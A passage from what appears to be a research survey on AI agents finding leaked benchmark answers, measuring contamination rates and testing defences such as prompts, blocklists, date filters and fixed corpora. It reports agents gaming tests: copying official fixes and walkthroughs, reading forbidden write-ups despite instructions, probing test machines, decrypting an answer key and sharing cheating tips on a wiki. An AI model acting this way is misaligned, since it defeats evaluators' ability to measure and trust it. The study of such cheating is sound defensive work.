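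Its builders responded with 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Question writers had to confirm that the answer did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question or a simple rewording of it. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets about equally hard. This supports the builders' view that BrowseComp had been rewarding memory.

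### Limiting time

Time limits work on students because looking things up is slow. In the trial by Lipner and colleagues, doctors took 110 seconds per question with the reference work and 79 without it. A doctor who worked at the open-book pace but had only the closed-book time would finish about 72 of every 100 questions. Students under such a limit have to know most of the material and save their searches for the few points they are unsure of.

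An agent faces no such trade-off. It can run a search and read the result in seconds, and some agents run several searches at once. Its speed also depends on hardware and server load, so the same time limit can be generous one day and tight the next. Wang and colleagues found that extra time raised people's accuracy from 59.2% to 71.4%, but agents' accuracy only from 34.0% to 40.1%. People also made about a third as many searches as agents did. Poor judgment about sources limited the agents more than lack of time did.

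A tight limit could even make copying more attractive. In the Open Library case, copying took the agent only a few steps, while an honest repair means reading the code, trying a change, running tests and often starting again. A shorter run would cut off honest attempts long before it stopped copying. A limit on searches or commands has the same weakness, because one good search may find a leaked answer. Evaluators may still need limits to control costs, or because speed is part of the job, but they should not count on them to prevent copying.

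### How long a question stays hard to look up

How hard a question is to look up depends on who is searching and when. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents (2025)* recounts that BrowseComp's question writers tried to ensure that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes, and checked that the models of the day failed too. By 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a BrowseComp score of 91.5% for the model of that name. People remain much worse at BrowseComp. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s tests, they solved only 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, even though they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

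Better searching explains only part of the rise, since newer models also know more and copies of the answers have spread online. Whatever each cause contributed, a check by human searchers in 2025 is weak evidence of what an agent can find in 2026. An evaluator who describes a question as hard to look up should report which agent failed to find the answer, with which tools and when, and should repeat the check with each new generation of models. A question built on last month's news also stops testing search once a model has trained on that news.

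### Rewriting a question

An invented example shows how to apply the advice. The original question is:

> How fast does alcohol leave an adult's blood?

One search gives the usual textbook figure, about 15 milligrams per 100 milliliters of blood per hour. The rewritten question supplies data:

> A man finishes his last drink at 20:45. Blood tests show 76 mg of alcohol per 100 ml at 21:00, 100 at 23:00, 80 at midnight and 60 at 01:00. When will the level reach 20?

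A good article on the subject helps with two facts. Alcohol leaves the blood at a nearly constant rate, and the level can go on rising for a while after the last drink as the body absorbs it. The 21:00 reading therefore belongs to the rise and has to be set aside. The other readings fall by 20 an hour, so the remaining 40 will take two hours and the answer is 03:00. The numbers also make several mistakes easy to recognize:

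| Answer | Likely method |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | Used this man's own rate from the falling readings |
| 03:40 | Used the textbook rate of 15 |
| About 05:20 | Assumed the level falls by a fixed proportion each hour, as it does for most drugs |
| 11:00 | Drew a straight line from the first reading to the last |

This is now a reasonable open-book question for a student. A capable agent, however, probably knows both facts already and would answer without searching, so the question tests reasoning but not the use of sources. To test both, the evaluator can add that the readings came from a particular model of blood analyzer and ask for the man's true level. Suppose the manufacturer announced last month that this analyzer reads 10 mg too high. The announcement gives only the correction, so the agent must still use the true readings of 90, 70 and 50 to work out that the level reaches 20 at 02:30.

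The evaluator can check the design with three runs. The agent should be unable to answer with the web but without the blood readings. It should answer 03:00 with the readings but without the web, because it has no information about the fault. It should reach 02:30 only when it has both. If it reaches 02:30 without the web, either the announcement was in its training data or the question reveals too much. If someone posts this version online with its solution, an agent can find 02:30 in a single search, but changing the readings produces a new version with a different answer.

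## How often agents find leaked answers

Researchers have recorded copying in as few as one run in a thousand and in well over half of an agent's passes. Much of this variation comes from where the answers were, which search tool the agent had, and what the researchers counted.

### Where answers leak

Dataset hosts are the most direct source, because benchmark builders upload their questions and answer keys there. The builders of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, restrict access to their files on Hugging Face. But anyone with access can post an open copy, and some people do.

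Exam questions spread further because students share them, often with worked answers, on study and homework sites such as Quizlet, Course Hero and Chegg. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* also checks for leaks on document-sharing services, on Facebook pages and in a research paper that reprints questions from a medical benchmark. Papers and blogs about a benchmark may print sample questions with their answers. Han and colleagues warn that publishing an agent's search logs can also spread test questions.

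Agents can find answers to hacking and programming tests in competition write-ups and later software releases, and sometimes in the code history or leftover files on the test machine.

Agents can also get answers from other test takers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that agents had used a public German wiki to share tips on cheating in evaluations. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), some agents used answers that others had posted after getting the same questions earlier. Answers shared this way can leak before any human has published them.

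### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues made the first systematic count of how often search agents find leaked answers. Between mid-May and mid-June 2025, they tested three agents from the company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its settings let a tester block particular sites or exclude pages published after a given date. The agents attempted Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA (four times) and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

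The researchers counted an attempt as contaminated if the agent retrieved a web address containing both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. The table gives the share of contaminated attempts.

| Benchmark | Attempts per agent | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
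| GPQA | 1,792 | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Their summary figure of about 3% describes Humanity's Last Exam well but is nearly three times too high for SimpleQA.

The check can err in both directions. It misses every copy outside Hugging Face and every copy on Hugging Face under a different name, which Han and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation. It can also flag unrelated pages, because for Humanity's Last Exam it looks for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". Even a correct match doesn't prove that the agent read the answer, since a dataset's front page may show only its description.

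The rates also depend heavily on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspect that some of those agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, upgrading the tools could let the agents find leaked answers there.

These figures are from mid-2025, and both the agents and the web have changed since. Han and colleagues asked for several open copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted, so a repeat of their experiment might find fewer copies, unless other people have posted new ones. Scores have also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score of 53.0% on the exam with tools. Anthropic had first reported 53.1% and lowered the figure after a better check found three more cases of cheating.

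### What a leak adds to a score

Finding a leaked answer raises an agent's score only if the agent would otherwise have got the question wrong. The total effect is

$$\text{inflation} = c\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $c$ is the share of questions for which the agent finds a leak, $a_{\text{leak}}$ is its accuracy on those questions, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy it would have had on the same questions without the leak. Transcripts provide the first two numbers. The third is harder, because it describes runs that never took place.

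Han and colleagues first compared the agents' accuracy on contaminated questions with their accuracy on the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly and scored about 7 points lower on the rest, but with only about 50 contaminated questions per agent, that difference was not statistically significant. Sonar Deep Research scored just 1.3 points higher on SimpleQA's contaminated questions. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, and if anything slightly worse.

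The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Sonar Deep Research also lost accuracy on GPQA, where the comparison between questions had shown no benefit from the leak.

The rerun is better evidence because it compares each question with itself. Comparing different questions can mislead because an agent's chance of finding a leak may be related to how hard the question is. Suppose an agent searches longest on the hardest questions and so finds leaks mostly for those. It gets 80% of them right with the leaks, but would get only 50% right without them. If it also gets 80% right on the easier questions, where it found no leaks, comparing the two groups will show no effect, even though the leaks added 30 points on the harder questions. The comparison can also overstate the effect of leaks, since famous problems may be both easy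 and widely copied.

Reruns can also give a wrong estimate of how much a leak helped. Blocking a whole site removes its honest material along with the leaked answers, which overstates the leak's effect. If the agent finds a second copy somewhere else, the rerun understates it. Chance also affects the result, especially when evaluators rerun only the questions that an agent passed. Some of those passes were lucky, and the agent would fail a few of those questions on a second attempt even if nothing had leaked.

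Anthropic's reruns on BrowseComp have this last weakness. Without the leaks, Claude Opus 4.6 still answered 8 of its 11 flagged questions correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the smaller model answered only 5 of 11 correctly. The leaks probably mattered more to the weaker model, but with so few questions and only one rerun, the difference could be due to chance. Han and colleagues avoided most of this bias by choosing questions based on what the agent had retrieved, whether or not its answer was right. Running the affected questions several times with the source open and several times with it blocked would give a firmer estimate.

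The effect on the whole benchmark was small. If blocking Hugging Face lowered performance on the contaminated questions by about 15 percentage points, the inflation on Humanity's Last Exam was about 3.4% of 15, or half a point. Hamin and Edelman report the 15% drop without saying that it applies only to the contaminated questions, so a reader could easily mistake it for a fall in the overall score. Han and colleagues argue that even 3% contamination can decide rankings on such a hard exam, noting that o3 led o4-mini on it by only 2.2 points. A half-point effect would not have reversed that lead, though it could decide a closer ranking.

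### Searching with the web partly closed

Hugging Face is only one source, so Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under other restrictions. In one condition the agents could not search, in another they could search only Hugging Face, and in a third they could use only pages published before the benchmark's release. The date limit should exclude copies of the benchmark and later discussion of it.

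Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. With the date limit, the agents still did much better than without search, so older pages contained a good deal of useful material. But they did worse than with the whole web, most clearly in the case of Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam.

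That drop suggests that answers may also leak through newer pages outside Hugging Face, such as blog posts and papers that discuss the questions. It does not measure those leaks, because the date limit also removes new pages with legitimate information, such as a clearer explanation of the relevant science. The filter is also imperfect because it relies on each page's recorded date and can let through pages without one.

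GPQA scores hardly changed across conditions, even when agents couldn't search. The agents could answer, without searching, most of the questions they got right, so neither honest research nor a leaked answer key could raise their scores much. GPQA still isn't safe to use with web access, because an agent that knew less science could gain more from the same leaked files.

### Medical exam questions

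*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* covers sources beyond Hugging Face and distinguishes three levels of leakage. In the mildest, benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include a web address associated with the benchmark or with exam questions. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's wording or the article it is based on, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question and the correct answer together.

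The researchers tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. They left out the shorter half of the questions in two benchmarks, MedMCQA and the medical part of the general-knowledge test MMLU, because short questions are more likely to need only a remembered fact. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, and the first includes every question with any grade of leakage.

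| Benchmark | Questions | Any grade | Context but no answer | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 5.5% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 30% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0% | 0.9% |

The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, which exam-preparation sites have copied for years. It found a smaller share of the answers to newer benchmarks, but it found some for every one.

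The large numbers in the "any grade" column may overstate leakage. The program that detects metadata leakage compares web addresses with a list of patterns that includes all of GitHub and bare words such as "test" and "question", so an unrelated page about a blood test could match. On five of the six benchmarks, a statistical model that followed the agent step by step showed that the agent was less likely to reach the right answer after a metadata match. Such a match may mostly indicate that the agent was struggling and had searched for longer.

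The check for explicit answers is much stricter. The researchers gave another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the question, its answer and the retrieved text, and told it to flag a leak only if the text contained long passages of the exact question with the correct answer attached. A similar practice question with a different patient did not count. People who reviewed the MedQA flags agreed with about 95% of them. On 160 Medbullets questions that people had labeled independently, every flag was correct and the check caught 83% of the leaks. The 83% is based on a dozen leaks at most, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

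In one MedQA transcript, Tongyi Deep Research was reasoning through a patient's case when it found the same question on Chegg, with the answer. It abandoned its reasoning and adopted Chegg's answer. Some sites list the options in a different order from the benchmark, so an agent that copies the letter can choose the wrong option at first, then correct itself a step or two later.

Across many runs on MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found an explicit answer, and 79% of the time at the next step. Both figures cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the increase. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of finding an answer, because the researchers counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong, and the agent would have solved some of these questions later without help.

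The researchers report that contamination inflated scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%). This comparison has the weakness already described, because it compares different questions. Copied answers can't explain the whole gap, since the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest must come from something else, such as chance or the other 72 questions being easier.

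The same subtraction on MedMCQA would mean that contamination lowered the score by about 3 points, even though the agent found the most answers on that benchmark. A better estimate compares the questions with explicit leaks, of which the agent got 95% right, with the others, of which it got 85% right. If it would have got 85% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If it would have got only 72% right, its score on the benchmark with search switched off, they added about 5.4. Both estimates are uncertain because the leaked questions may have been harder or easier than average. But both are well below the 15 points that the agent gained from search as a whole, which suggests that honest research accounted for most of the improvement.

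The researchers also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents and checked the pages they had visited. Gemini Deep Research had opened a page with the question and its answer for 60 of the 100, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu Deep Research for none. Tongyi's rate on the full MedQA set was under 3%. The methods of checking differed somewhat, but a gap this large again shows that the rate depends heavily on the search system.

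Gemini found leaked answers far more often than Tongyi did on MedMCQA, but they could hardly improve its score, which was already 97% without the web and rose only to 99% with it. A high leak rate is a warning about the benchmark, but an evaluator still has to check whether the leaks changed the result.

Valyu had found no leaked answers, apparently because it searches curated sources, such as the medical literature database PubMed, where nobody posts exam answers. So the researchers tried it on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles, and found leaks for 65 of 100 questions by one count and 78% by another. Restricting a search tool protects a test only if the tool can't search the sources the test was built from.

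### Hacking puzzles and software repairs

Agents with a command line can fetch an answer themselves, even without a search engine. CAISI used a model to look for this in records of its past tests, and people then confirmed every successful case. CAISI had collected those records for other purposes, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues designed their 22-model study to measure cheating.

On Cybench's 40 puzzles, GPT-5 passed by finding a solution online three times and o3 once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded several walkthroughs, searched their text for "HTB", the letters that mark the secret string in that competition, and submitted the string it found. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 repairs once, and o3 copied from a newer version of the code in two of its attempts. In one of them, it wrote that it would download the change from GitHub "for a lesson".

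Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that these cases made up at least 0.3% of all Cybench runs and 0.1% of all SWE-bench Verified runs. These averages include many runs by models that never copied successfully. For o3 alone, the rate on SWE-bench Verified was 0.4%, four to five times the average. Evaluators testing a strong new model should look at the rates for the strongest models in the sample, since weaker ones may lack the skill to find the answer.

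The figures are lower bounds because CAISI's tool may have missed cases. They also exclude failed attempts to pass in unintended ways, and CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. For example, Claude Opus 4 searched a project's code history and found a later change to tests for the bug it was fixing, though CAISI found no run in which it read the official fix. A small change in how an evaluator prepares the code could let an agent find and copy the fix through a similar search.

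In SWE-bench Pro, agents could find answers in both the code history and the public repository. In the Open Library case, Claude Opus 4.8 copied the fix from the public repository. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents using both sources in the Center's own tests. The Center's staff then patched the dataset.

It is harder to say how common this was. Shao and colleagues found score-inflating shortcuts in 14 of 130 SWE-bench Pro runs (11%) and 23 of 106 SWE-bench Verified runs (22%), but they had picked those runs because they already looked suspicious. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary runs, and they are not evidence that copying was twice as common on Verified. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models became better at writing software in that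 time, but pass rates alone cannot show how much of the rise came from that improvement and how much from copied repairs.

### When most passes are copied

The highest rates come from Frontier Science, the test whose source papers can contain the required analysis. Shao and colleagues examined every passing run from 960 attempts, half by GPT-5.5 and half by Kimi K2.6. They attributed 61% of GPT-5.5's passes and 66% of Kimi's to answers available in public sources, mostly the original papers. The true shares may be higher, because on 53 runs that people had labeled, their automated judge missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 solutions that were not copied.

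Agents are more likely to come across leaked answers when working on research questions than when repairing software. A programmer can fix most bugs by reading the code, and an agent has to go out of its way to find the official fix. With a research question, the agent starts by searching the scientific literature, and a good search will often turn up the paper the question came from.

Agents can also rank differently depending on whether copying is measured as a share of passes or of attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of its 480 attempts and Kimi passed 211 of 480. Copied answers made up a smaller share of GPT-5.5's passes, but because it passed more often, it copied successfully in about 36% of its attempts, against 29% for Kimi. CAISI's percentages are shares of all runs, so they are comparable with the 36% and 29%. Even on that basis, agents copied successfully about a hundred times as often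 on Frontier Science as on Cybench.

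## Rules, blocklists and fixed document collections

Evaluators have several ways to keep known answers away from an agent. The weakest is to tell it not to look for them, and the strongest is to cut off its web access. Stronger measures usually remove more of the resources the agent would have in real use, so evaluators have to decide how much realism to give up for protection.

### Telling the agent not to look

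Kouremetis and colleagues measured how much telling agents not to cheat achieves on its own. They gave 22 models from seven companies a command line, tools for searching and reading the web, and the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles in Cybench. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability, and not to search for the solution or read the secret string from the test machine. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions in more detail, warned of monitoring, and said that cheating would mean automatic failure even if the answer was correct.

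The researchers audited all 1,518 resulting runs. A model read each transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious commands and queries. When the two disagreed, the model reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. One of the tested models had mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard prompt, so the researchers excluded its 23 runs with that prompt and analyzed the other 1,495.

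| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analyzed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models attempted to cheat at least once, and the worst-affected model's pass rate was five times its solve rate. Of the 78 cheated passes, 40 were on the five puzzles that no agent passed without cheating at baseline.

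The solve rate rose when the rules became stricter. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that agents put more effort into the puzzle once they could not look up the answer. Part of the rise probably also comes from their rule that any search for a write-up makes a pass count as cheated. Under that rule, an agent that could have solved the puzzle anyway gets credit only if the prompt stops it from searching. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had 8 clean passes at baseline and 20 under the standard prompt. From baseline to severe, cheated passes fell by 67 and clean passes rose by 42, which suggests that many of the agents that cheated could have solved the puzzle without doing so.

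Eight models still passed by cheating under the severe prompt. Web cheating fell from 161 runs at baseline to 25, but the number of runs in which agents probed the test machine for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that never did this at baseline did it under the severe prompt. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up and reasoned that the rules forbade reading it. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened the write-up and used the solution.

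These results are more reliable for the group of models than for any single model. When two runs both involved no cheating, the same model got different results on the same puzzle 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four puzzles or fewer for one model.

### Why earlier audits found less

CAISI found successful copying in only about 0.3% of Cybench runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an audit by Stein, Brown and others that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. They attribute their higher rate partly to counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. That cannot be the main reason, because their rate is still much higher when only cheated passes are counted. Their 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all baseline runs, about fifty times CAISI's rate, and 37.1% of passes, about eleven times the rate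 in the other audit.

The agents' tools probably made a large difference. These agents had a search engine, while CAISI's had to reach the web through their coding tools. The baseline prompt also contained no warning, whereas other evaluators' default prompts may already discourage cheating. The rule about searches here is broader than the one in Stein and Brown's audit, which counted only confirmed downloads. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. But an evaluator who provides web search and no warning should expect results closer to the higher figures.

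### Honor codes for students

Schools also ask test takers to promise not to cheat, but controlled studies of such promises have produced conflicting results. *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomized experiment in which students who had to read and acknowledge an honesty statement did not score significantly differently on exams from other students. The experiment used exam performance as a stand-in for cheating, so it could have missed a modest change in cheating.

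In two double-blind randomized studies summarized by EdCentral, Zhao and colleagues gave students at a university in eastern China quiz booklets with different honor code reminders, or none, during an unproctored psychology quiz. To measure cheating more directly, the quizzes included items that students could not solve without cheating. Students who received reminders cheated less. In online courses, honor codes have made little difference, while warnings about the consequences of cheating have looked more promising.

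Even the standard prompt, which contained no threat, cut agents' attempts by almost half. A likely reason is that it gave them new information. Students usually know that copying in an exam is forbidden, so an honor code only reminds them. At baseline, the agents had web tools and no rule against using them to find solutions, so many may have treated this as allowed.

The severe prompt worked even better, which resembles the findings on warnings. But it added a threat, a mention of monitoring and a more detailed list of forbidden actions at once, and any of these could explain the improvement. If the list explains most of it, the agents may have just needed clearer rules. An evaluator could check this by testing a prompt with the list but without the threat.

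An instruction leaves every tool in place, so it reduces realism only slightly and costs almost no money. Evaluators should use one by default, but they still need to check whether agents followed it.

### Blocking pages by name

A blocklist works whether or not the agent cooperates. The software that runs the agent's searches refuses any request that matches a list of forbidden sites and words. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter for agents that do long web searches. The page-reading tool refuses to open pages on known hosts of benchmark files, including parts of Hugging Face and GitHub, or any address that contains a benchmark's name. The search tool applies the same rules to the agent's queries and the results.

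They tested five other developers' agents with and without these defenses, which also stopped agents from reading answer files on the test machine. A run counted as leaked if its searches or page requests matched a pattern associated with benchmarks and a model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. The scores are for BrowseComp.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before → after | Overall accuracy, before → after |
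|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

Filtering out the leaks lowered the overall score by less than a point for three of the five agents. Agents-A1 lost 5.1 points, because it found leaks most often and did much worse without them. The filter did not change the order of the five agents, but it does affect how Agents-A1 compares with Glasseeker-9B, Pang and colleagues' own agent. Glasseeker's filtered score of 61.6% is above Agents-A1's filtered score but below its unfiltered one. This comparison also needs some caution because Pang and colleagues let Glasseeker restart up to four times if it ran out of turns. Its first attempts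 alone scored 54.5%.

The filter blocks whole sections of a site, so the drops may also reflect the loss of some honest work, as in Han and colleagues' reruns without Hugging Face.

Blocklists fail mainly because answers spread to places that nobody thought to list. Pang and colleagues found agents reading answers in other agents' published logs and in research papers that printed sample questions beside the correct answers. A paper's address need not contain the benchmark's name. In another run, an agent searched for the exact wording of a question, and the preview in the search results already showed the answer. Blocking the page itself would have been too late, so a filter has to cover previews as well. (That agent had already found the answer in independent sources, so the leak may not have changed its score.)

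Paraphrases are even harder to filter out. If a blogger rewords a question, explains how to solve it and never mentions the benchmark, a filter that matches names or exact wording will let the page through. Pang and colleagues' leak count would probably miss it too, because the count requires both a suspicious request and a close match to the original question. Their leak rates are therefore better read as minimums.

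### Restricted, marked and encrypted files

Benchmark builders can also restrict access to the answer file, as Humanity's Last Exam does. This keeps out casual visitors and simple web crawlers, but it does not stop people with access from posting copies publicly.

A marker string, often called a canary, is unique text that builders put in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find and remove those files from their training data. The string does not stop an agent from opening a file during a test unless the evaluator's tools also look for it. People who copy only the questions and answers may leave the string out, and a paraphrase will not contain it.

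Encrypting a published answer key keeps readable answers out of search results and training data, but it protects less well against a capable agent that is trying to find them. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was being tested on and then obtained the answer key, which had been published in encrypted form. Builders who do not need to publish an answer file can avoid this risk by keeping it on a private grading server.

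### Limiting search by date

A date limit like the one Han and colleagues tried should exclude mirrors, paraphrases and later discussion without anyone having to list them, but search engines often get a page's date wrong or return an old page with new text on it.

The best evidence comes from research on forecasting. To test a forecaster quickly, researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to hide everything published since the question was first asked. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether search engines' date limits can do this. They ran 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 pages per question. A model then graded how much each page revealed about the answer.

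| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's grades exactly matched human grades on 76% of a 134-page sample, and most disagreements were between neighboring grades. The rates could therefore be off by a fair amount, but not by enough to make the date limits look reliable.

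El Lahib and colleagues traced the leaks to four causes. Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and listed launches up to 2023. Others were unchanged articles with a sidebar of recent headlines. Some carried the wrong date, such as a page that gave its last update as 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Others gave the answer away by omission. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had occurred.

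Search rankings can also leak information, even if every page predates the cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020. The top results concerned US politics, although the phrase gained its political meaning only in January 2021.

Such leaks can greatly improve a score. El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as without any pages (0.244), and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. The experiment exaggerates the effect in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the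 answer and separated the leaking pages from the clean ones. In an ordinary test, an agent would have to find the few useful pages among about a hundred.

The leak rates probably overstate the problem for exam questions as well. Reporters and website owners keep adding the outcomes of elections and wars to ordinary pages, but few people add benchmark answers to old articles. Software repairs are more like forecasting questions, since projects keep updating their documentation and release notes at the same addresses. Older cutoffs are also riskier, with about 46% of Google's pages leaking later information for questions from 2021, against 27% for those from 2025.

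### Screening each page

Evaluators can add a second check in which a model reads each page before the agent does. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines this check with the search engine's own date limit, date restrictions on other tools and a block on sites that publish the outcomes. Such checks catch many pages that a date limit misses, but they still let through some pages that reveal the answer and block some that don't.

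One design choice is whether to show the screening model the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives its filter the answer, which helps it recognize leaks. But the filter may then also remove legitimate articles published before the cutoff that correctly predicted the outcome. Removing only the correct predictions would distort the evidence the agent sees.

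Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid this by hiding the question and the answer from their screening model. The model judges only whether the text was public before the cutoff and withholds pages whose timing is unclear. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, surely including some harmless ones. When they repeated the check on 3,087 pages with the model using more computation, it found leaks in 14 pages that it had passed the first time.

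Even a low error rate adds up over a long search. *OracleProto* (2026), another test of forecasters, reports that 137 of 10,000 audited search results (1.37%) contained facts from after the cutoff, despite having passed its filter. If these leaks were spread at random, an agent that received 100 filtered results would have about a 75% chance of seeing at least one. The chance of a damaging leak is lower, because many of these facts would not give away the answer and leaks tend to cluster around particular questions. Evaluators should still count leaks per question as well as per page.

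### Searching a fixed collection

With a fixed document collection, or frozen corpus, the evaluator doesn't have to screen pages during the test. The evaluator saves a set of documents beforehand, and the agent's search tool returns results only from that set. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides such a collection for BrowseComp, which originally came with questions and answers but no source pages.

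The researchers first gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then checked the pages, marked the passages that justified each clue and looked for replacements where the evidence was insufficient, which took more than 400 hours. To make the search difficult, the researchers also collected misleading pages. They had a model split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and saved the results. The finished collection has 100,195 documents and 830 questions, with an average of six supporting documents per question.

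With the documents fixed, evaluators can change the search tool and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches passages by meaning.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

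GPT-5 beat o3 when both used the same search tool, but o3 with the better tool beat GPT-5 with the worse one. Companies often test their agents on the live web with their own search engines, so people comparing those results could easily pick the wrong model. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents directly, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. This suggests that its low scores came mostly from failing to find the evidence rather than from reasoning poorly about it.

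A fixed collection also makes tests from different months comparable. Pages on the live web disappear or change, and *UniACE* (2026) notes that this had made a substantial portion of the original BrowseComp tasks unsolvable. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks agents' claims against the current version of the pages they cite, so its scores can change when the pages do. The same saved answers scored 69.0% at first and 61.4% when a judge rechecked them 30 days later, although the agents' relative positions stayed much the same.

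### What a fixed collection leaves out

In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent searches a fixed collection instead of the whole web, and the collection contains the evidence for every question. The benchmark leaves out 436 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, many because o3 and the students could not assemble the evidence. The remaining questions may therefore be easier to research than the ones left out.

The size of the collection also matters. Chen and colleagues enlarged theirs to 9.8 million documents and concluded that their findings about which tools and agents did better still held. But they checked this with only two models, neither of which scored above about 10% on the original collection, so the result is weak evidence about strong agents. More recent work uses much larger collections. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on the BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million documents from a web collection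 that other researchers built independently of the benchmark, which gives agents far more irrelevant material to get through.

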